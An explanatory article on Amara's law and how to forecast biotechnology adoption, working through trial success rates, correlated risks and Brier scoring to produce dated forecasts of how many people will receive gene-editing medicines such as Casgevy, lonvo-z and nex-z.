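The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of them go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

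These estimates imply that of every ten breakthrough technologies, about five fall into the trough, and two of those recover. The other five never go through the full boom and bust, though some still become widely used. By this reckoning, an investor in 2003 who knew only that gene therapy was in a slump should have given it about a 40% chance of recovering. Gene therapy did recover, but people who cite it as a typical case overlook the estimated 60% of technologies in the trough that don't.

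Even a recovery in expectations may have little to do with the technology. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida showed that social dynamics alone can produce the entire curve, including the final rise, whether or not the technology has matured or spread. If they are right, the number of patients a treatment has helped is better evidence that it has improved than renewed excitement in newspapers or among investors, which is poor evidence.

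### Two successes out of ten

Survivorship bias can make Amara's law look universal even when it doesn't hold for most technologies. Suppose ten technologies attract great excitement, but eight fail and two transform an industry. Twenty-five years later, people still talk about the two. Both disappointed their supporters early on and eventually surprised the sceptics, so every example people remember fits the law.

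Suppose forecasters had expected each of the ten to be worth 100 units after 25 years, and the two successes turned out to be worth 300 each. The forecasts for those two were only a third of the outcome. But the forecasts for all ten add up to 1,000 and the outcomes to 600, so the forecasts as a group were much too high. The forecast total would be too low only if the two successes were worth more than 500 each.

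If they were worth 600 each, people would have underestimated the ten technologies as a group while overestimating eight of them. It is therefore important to say whether a test counts technologies or adds up their effects. A government that funds hundreds of projects can reasonably care about the total, but a huge success in vaccines doesn't help someone who needs a treatment for Huntington's disease.

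The published studies are partly biased in the opposite direction, because they start from forecasts and so miss the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti think this may be a far more serious limitation of their work than the subjective scoring. The second half of Amara's law may be true mainly of surprises like prenatal blood tests, which a study of old forecasts would miss.

By 2019, Muehlhauser had searched for but not found a large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the usual problems, such as vague wording, unstated confidence and the lack of a simple method for comparison. As of 2026, there still seems to be no study that takes a large sample of biotechnology forecasts and measures whether they were too high or too low at each time horizon.

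Such a study is feasible, though slow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his research on political judgement, asked experts precise questions about topics such as elections, economic growth and weapons, mostly looking one, three, five, ten or 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The last were due by 2026. If someone asked biotechnologists similar questions today, the first 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2051.

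## How should a forecaster use the law at different horizons?

Amara's law doesn't tell a forecaster how far to lower a two-year forecast or raise a twenty-year one, and the large studies found no general tendency to underestimate technology at long horizons. The law is more useful as a reminder of two mistakes. Forecasters looking a few years ahead tend to overlook steps that still have to go right, while those looking decades ahead can leave out an unlikely but enormous success. This procedure guards against both:

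1. Turn the claim into a question with a date and a number.
2. List the steps that remain.
3. Find out how often comparable projects completed those steps, and how long they took.
4. Estimate how many people would use the product if it succeeded.
5. Put a probability on permanent failure.
6. Choose dates for revising the forecast, and score it when each deadline arrives.

### From a claim to a question

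*The Bio Revolution*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey in 2020, estimates that biotechnology could address "at least 45 percent of the current global disease burden". The estimate assumes only "science that is conceivable today". Nobody can score it, because it has no date and "address" could mean anything from a cure to a slightly better test. Readers could easily mistake this claim about technical capability for a forecast about health.

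McKinsey's *the bio revolution is changing business and society* also forecasts that biotechnology could relieve 1% to 3% of the disease burden in the next 10 to 20 years, roughly the combined burden of lung, breast and prostate cancer. The headline figure is 15 to 45 times as large.

Researchers measure disease burden in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death, and the world loses about 2.5 billion of them a year. A forecaster could ask whether biotechnologies introduced since 2020 will save at least 25 million healthy years, or 1% of that total, in 2040. Nobody can observe a 2040 without those technologies, so to make the question scorable, the forecaster also has to decide in advance how to estimate the years saved, such as by multiplying the number of people treated by the average benefit in trials.

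If curing a baby with severe spinal muscular atrophy saves 60 healthy years, preventing 1% of the world's annual disease burden would take more than 400,000 such cures a year. Doctors have given Zolgensma to only a little over 4,000 children since 2019. Halving malaria would be enough, because the world loses roughly 50 million healthy years to it annually. The forecaster must decide whether to count covid vaccines, which prevented millions of deaths in 2021 and may have passed 1% in that year alone.

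The remaining steps are easier to work through with a narrower question: how many people worldwide will have received an approved gene-editing medicine by the end of 2027, 2031, 2036 and 2051? Each person counts once, and only if they were treated outside a trial. Hundreds of people have received Intellia's nex-z in trials, so including trial patients would probably more than double today's total. The count includes people who receive edited cells from a donor. It excludes RNA drugs and treatments that only add a gene with a virus, which rules out most CAR-T therapies.

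### The remaining steps and their odds

The developers of CTX310, the CRISPR treatment for high triglycerides, have to finish the early trials, settle on a dose, run a large trial, win approval, and then persuade insurers to pay for it and patients to take it, many of whom could take a pill instead. The FDA has given CTX310 two special designations for promising therapies, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). These bring closer advice from the agency and may speed up its review, but the company still has to complete every step.

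Writing the steps down helps because their probabilities multiply. A plan with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only a 33% chance of succeeding.

For treatments in trials, a forecaster can start from past success rates. The first two columns below show the chances of approval reported in *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*, which come from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dividing the chance of approval at one stage by the chance at the next gives the chance of getting through the earlier stage.

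| Current stage | Chance of eventual approval | Chance of getting through this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 10.8% | 68% |
| Phase 2 | 16.0% | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 44.1% | 44%, including approval |

Phase 2 is the hardest stage. Conventional drugs have a similar record. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of 7,455 drug programmes from 2006 to 2015. In that analysis, 30.7% of candidates got through phase 2, and the overall chance of approval was 9.6%.

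The source of such rates also matters. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates could be biased because they relied on fairly small samples from databases compiled by the drug industry. Their own estimates used records on more than 21,000 compounds.

The rates are only a starting point. Intellia's lonvo-z, for hereditary angioedema, has already succeeded in phase 3, so 44% would be much too low for it. Regulators have historically approved about 85% of drugs whose developers applied for approval. The death in the nex-z trial is a reason to choose a lower figure, since both drugs edit liver cells in the same way. But lonvo-z worked very well, and according to Intellia Therapeutics (2026), the FDA said it had no current plans to consult outside advisers. An estimate of 85% therefore seems reasonable.

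Drugs have typically spent about eight years in trials, but some steps go much faster. Intellia enrolled all 80 patients for its phase 3 trial in nine months, and the FDA extended Casgevy's approval to young children 53 days after Vertex applied, according to Vertex (2026). Both steps came late in development, when the companies already had years of data, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a treatment now in phase 1 will arrive.

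#### Programmes that fail together

Forecasters often want to know whether any of several treatments will succeed. Suppose five programmes each have a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared problem that would stop all five, such as a danger in the delivery method they all use. For each programme to keep its overall chance of 30%, it must have a 37.5% chance when there is no shared problem, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. The chance of at least one success is then

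0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁵) = 72%

The average number of successes is 1.5 in both cases, but the chance of having none rises from 17% to 28%.

A possible shared problem also changes how much forecasters can learn from each result. If the programmes are independent, one failure doesn't change the others' chances of success. If they might share a problem, one failure lowers the chance for each of the rest from 30% to about 27%, and two failures lower it to about 23%. A single success rules out the shared problem and raises the chance for each of the others to 37.5%.

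One patient's liver damage, for example, stopped both phase 3 trials of nex-z (Intellia Therapeutics, 2025). The company has since analysed more than 600 patient samples and found that the highest liver enzyme readings, a sign of damage, occurred in people with one variant of an immune-system gene. If that holds up, doctors could screen for the variant, and the danger would be limited to some patients rather than common to all gene editing in the liver. But Intellia has a strong interest in that conclusion, so a forecaster should wait for regulators' view before ruling out a shared problem.

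Some researchers already allow for shared risks. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* assumes, in its simulation, a 90% correlation between programmes for the same disease, because such programmes often use similar methods. Changing the correlation made little difference to the results, but this is less surprising for an estimate of national spending across many diseases than it would be for one disease.

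### Adoption and permanent failure

It is best to estimate adoption assuming the product succeeds, and then account for the chance of failure. Suppose a treatment has a 44% chance of approval and would reach 4,000 people if approved. The average is 1,760 people, but the treatment would actually reach 4,000 or none. A hospital that prepared for 1,760 patients would have far too many beds or far too few.

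The French forecast starts from the number of people with each disease, using the lowest estimate where databases disagree. This gives an upper limit on adoption, which may never be approached in practice. Only about 0.3% of people eligible for Casgevy have received it so far. For the first few years, the number of patients already preparing for treatment is a much better guide to actual use than the number eligible.

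Many technologies never reach any patients, and a forecast has to include that possibility even at long horizons. Consider a technology with these prospects over 25 years:

| People reached | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 20 million | 20% |

The median outcome, the middle one when all possibilities are ranked, is zero. But the mean is 0.25 × 1 million + 0.20 × 20 million = 4.25 million. So one expert can say that the technology will probably disappoint and another that its expected effect is large, and both can be right.

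This suggests another reason why the second half of Amara's law might seem true. Forecasters who report the most likely outcome for many such technologies will predict zero every time. They will be exactly right in 55% of cases, but their forecasts will be too low by an average of 4.25 million people. They would have made no error of judgement, but they would have reported the median, which is also zero, to people who wanted the mean.

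### How many people will receive a gene-editing medicine?

These forecasts count everyone treated since Casgevy's first approval in 2023. The ranges are meant to contain the outcome four times out of five.

| By the end of | Median | Range | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 640 | 480–950 | Patients already preparing for Casgevy; the decision on lonvo-z |
| 2031 | 5,000 | 2,500–12,000 | Trials now under way |
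| 2036 | 25,000 | 8,000–120,000 | New products and their prices |
| 2051 | 400,000 | 50,000–50 million | Whether editing is ever used for common diseases |

The top of the forecast range is twice the bottom at one year and a thousand times the bottom at 25 years, so a narrow range for 2051 would imply more precision than the forecast has.

#### One year

Judging from Casgevy's sales, about 190 people had received it by the end of September 2026. At the same pace, the total will be about 245 by the end of December.

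The number of people who start the Casgevy treatment process in one year has been a good guide to the number treated in the next. In 2024, 109 people started, and 64 received their edited cells in 2025, or 59% as many. In 2025, 301 started, and about 175 infusions look likely for 2026, or 58% as many. About 340 more people started between January and the autumn of 2026, a pace of roughly 450 a year. If the ratio holds, about 260 people will receive Casgevy in 2027, bringing the total to about 510.

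Two years of data are weak evidence for a ratio, and the second year's figure is estimated from sales. The number of people who start is also a loose measure of how many will be treated. Vertex (2026) recorded only 147 first cell collections in 2025, about half the number of people who started that year, so many of those people were still some way from treatment, and some will drop out.

The number of treatment centres should not be the main limit. The Fierce Pharma article *Vertex's Casgevy breaks ground with 1st commercial patient infusions* reported in late 2024 that Vertex had set up 45 centres and was aiming for 75. With 75 centres, 260 infusions would mean an average of three or four patients per centre in a year. Shortages of beds and trained staff at the busiest centres could still cause delays.

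Lonvo-z is harder to predict. The FDA is due to decide in March, and Intellia Therapeutics (2026) plans to start selling the drug in the first half of 2027. Patients need only one infusion at an outpatient clinic, so use could grow much faster than Casgevy's did. But insurers usually take months to agree terms for a new treatment, and most patients already have drugs that work. The forecast assumes that 150 people will receive lonvo-z by the end of 2027 if it is approved, with a plausible range of 50 to 400. That would bring the total to about 660, compared with about 510 without approval. Beam's risto-cel could also win approval in 2027, but probably too late to treat many people that year.

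#### Five years

The result in 2031 will depend mainly on treatments already in late trials or beyond. The chances for lonvo-z and nex-z come from the success rates above, while the patient numbers are assumptions.

| Treatment | Chance of approval | People treated by the end of 2031 if approved | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casgevy and risto-cel | Casgevy already approved | 2,400 | 2,400 |
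| Lonvo-z | 85% | 1,800 | 1,530 |
| Nex-z | 44% | 4,000 | 1,760 |
| Anything now in earlier trials | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The first row assumes that yearly infusions grow by 25% a year after 2027. With no growth the figure would be about 1,600, and with 50% growth about 3,700. Casgevy and risto-cel share a row because they treat the same patients and need the same hospital beds.

Hereditary angioedema affects about one person in 50,000, or roughly 7,000 Americans, so 1,800 patients worldwide would be a good start for lonvo-z but far from complete adoption. Nex-z has a larger potential market because many older people have the heart disease it treats, but it also has further to go and will compete with several established drugs.

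The contributions add up to about 5,800 people. But the most likely outcome is that nex-z fails and regulators approve lonvo-z, which would make the total about 4,200. If the two decisions are independent, the probability of this is about 48%, and the probability that both succeed, which would make the total about 8,200, is about 37%. The median of 5,000 lies between these two totals and also allows for errors in the patient numbers.

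Short-run optimism is especially risky here because companies' timetables don't allow for setbacks. If nex-z's approval slips from 2029 to 2031, most of its 4,000 patients will fall outside the five-year count, though they may be treated soon afterwards.

#### Ten years

Treatments now in phase 1 could reach patients in the mid-2030s. CRISPR Therapeutics has begun trials of in vivo editing for high blood pressure and for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disease of the lungs and liver. It is also testing edited donor T cells in people with lupus and other autoimmune diseases. If ten such programmes exist across the industry and each has a 10.8% chance of approval, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%. Problems shared across programmes would lower that figure, and a treatment approved in 2035 would have little time to spread. A 30% chance that one of them is in wide use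 by 2036 seems about right.

The forecast makes these further assumptions about the number of people treated by then:

- Casgevy and risto-cel reach 9,000, if infusions keep growing by 25% a year.
- Lonvo-z reaches 6,000 if approved.
- Nex-z reaches 25,000 if approved.
- A treatment now in phase 1 reaches 20,000 if it comes into wide use.

Weighting each figure by its probability gives a mean of about 31,000. The median is lower, at about 25,000, because nex-z is more likely to fail than succeed.

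Price could hold the total down even if the trials go well. At Casgevy's US list price of $2.2 million, 25,000 treatments would cost $55 billion and a million would cost $2.2 trillion, so an edit for a common disease would have to sell for thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. That may be possible with in vivo editing, since one batch can treat many patients, but a company with no competitors has little reason to price the drug near its manufacturing cost.

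For Americans who already have insurance, replacing the chemotherapy that prepares patients for Casgevy with something gentler would help more than lowering the price. Vertex is working on a replacement, but as of August 2026 it had not tested one in people. If development takes the usual eight years from the first trial, few patients will benefit before 2036.

#### Twenty-five years

Current trials provide little evidence about 2051, so scenarios are more useful than a growth rate. The probabilities and other numbers below are rough judgements.

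| Scenario | Probability | People treated by the end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors abandon editing because of late side effects or better drugs | 10% | 30,000 |
| Editing remains a specialist treatment, mostly for rare diseases | 45% | 200,000 |
| Sickle cell treatment becomes simple enough for widespread use in Africa and India | 30% | 2 million |
| Healthy or mildly ill people have one infusion to prevent heart disease | 15% | 50 million |

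The mean is about 8.2 million people, roughly 20 times the median of 400,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the scenario in the last row. If the chance of that scenario were 5% instead of 15%, and rare-disease treatment were correspondingly more likely, the mean would fall to 3.2 million but the median would hardly change. People who disagree about the long-run importance of gene editing may therefore agree about almost everything except one unlikely scenario.

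The last scenario could fail even if editing is safe and works well. Preventing heart disease by permanently changing a healthy person's DNA has to be better than using cheap pills and occasional injections, which will also improve over 25 years. In the 1990s, forecasters expected gene therapy to treat HIV and cystic fibrosis, but other drugs succeeded first.

A forecaster can use Amara's law here to check for outcomes they have failed to imagine. Someone who extended Casgevy's growth to 2051 would leave out the last two rows, because Casgevy requires chemotherapy and a specialist hospital. But the law doesn't justify raising the 15%. That would take evidence, such as a large trial in which editing prevented heart attacks.

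### Revising and scoring the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance when to revise the forecast and what would change it. One such time is when the FDA decides on lonvo-z. Approval would settle one uncertainty and slightly improve the outlook for nex-z. The effect of a rejection would depend on the reason. A manufacturing problem would delay only lonvo-z, while doubts about the long-term safety of editing the liver would lower every forecast from 2031 onward. The forecaster should also check Vertex's quarterly results to see whether Casgevy is growing as assumed.

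A forecaster should keep the original forecast and add each revision beside it with its own date. If they overwrite old forecasts, they will be left with accurate forecasts made one month ahead and no record of how well they predicted ten years ahead.

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single forecast it is

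(p − o)²

where p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

If a forecaster gives lonvo-z an 85% chance of approval, the Brier score is 0.15² = 0.0225 if it is approved and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it isn't. A forecaster who believes the 85% can expect an average score of 0.1275. Claiming 99% would raise the expected score to 0.147, which is worse, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

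To score the forecast of patient numbers in this way, the forecaster has to turn it into yes-or-no questions:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| FDA approves lonvo-z by the end of 2027 | 85% |
| More than 500 people treated by the end of 2027 | 85% |
| More than 1,000 people treated by the end of 2027 | 8% |
| More than 3,000 people treated by the end of 2031 | 85% |
| More than 10,000 people treated by the end of 2031 | 15% |
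| More than 100,000 people treated by the end of 2036 | 12% |
| More than 1 million people treated by the end of 2051 | 40% |

None of the thresholds is a median, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Seven questions are too few to judge a forecaster by, especially when several depend on the same drug. A fair test would need dozens of questions about different technologies.

The Brier score can't test Amara's law by itself, because squaring an error removes its sign. The forecaster should also record the average of p − o (the forecast probability minus the outcome) at each horizon. For events that count as progress, a positive average means too much optimism and a negative one means too little. The clinical researchers gave their trials a 72.2% chance of closing on time, but 13.4% did, so their average error was +59 percentage points.

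### Common misuses

The list of steps a technology still has to complete gives a better idea of how much time to add to a forecast than the fixed delay, say five years, that some people add to every forecast. A fixed delay would have made the forecasts for covid vaccines and the $1,000 genome worse, because both arrived earlier than experts expected. Five extra years would also be far too many for Lonvo-z, which is waiting for one decision with a published date, but may be too few for a way of editing blood stem cells inside the body, which still has to go through every phase of trials.

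A large fall in a company's share price doesn't show that the price is too low, though investors sometimes treat the law as advice to buy whatever has just failed. Many technologies that disappoint never recover; The Economist estimates about six in ten. When one does recover, the profits may go to someone else. A struggling biotechnology company often has to sell new shares to pay for its next trial, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of any eventual success. Intellia raised about $195 million this way in April 2026, even after good results with lonvo-z. An investor therefore needs to estimate the chance of recovery, the company's share of the market and the number of shares it will have issued by then, and compare the value these imply with today's price.

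A forecaster can also easily correct a forecast twice. Suppose a company expects 10,000 patients, and an analyst multiplies by a 44% chance of approval and publishes 4,400. A reader who has heard that biotechnology forecasts are too optimistic might apply the same discount again and get 1,936. The French forecast already includes the chance of failure and uses low estimates of how many people have each disease, so a reader should look for specific mistakes in it before reducing the numbers further.

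A forecaster can make the same mistake in the other direction. McKinsey's figures already follow the pattern of Amara's law, with 1% to 3% of the disease burden in the first two decades and 45% at some later date. Raising the 45% because people underestimate the long run would add optimism to an estimate that already includes it and has no deadline.
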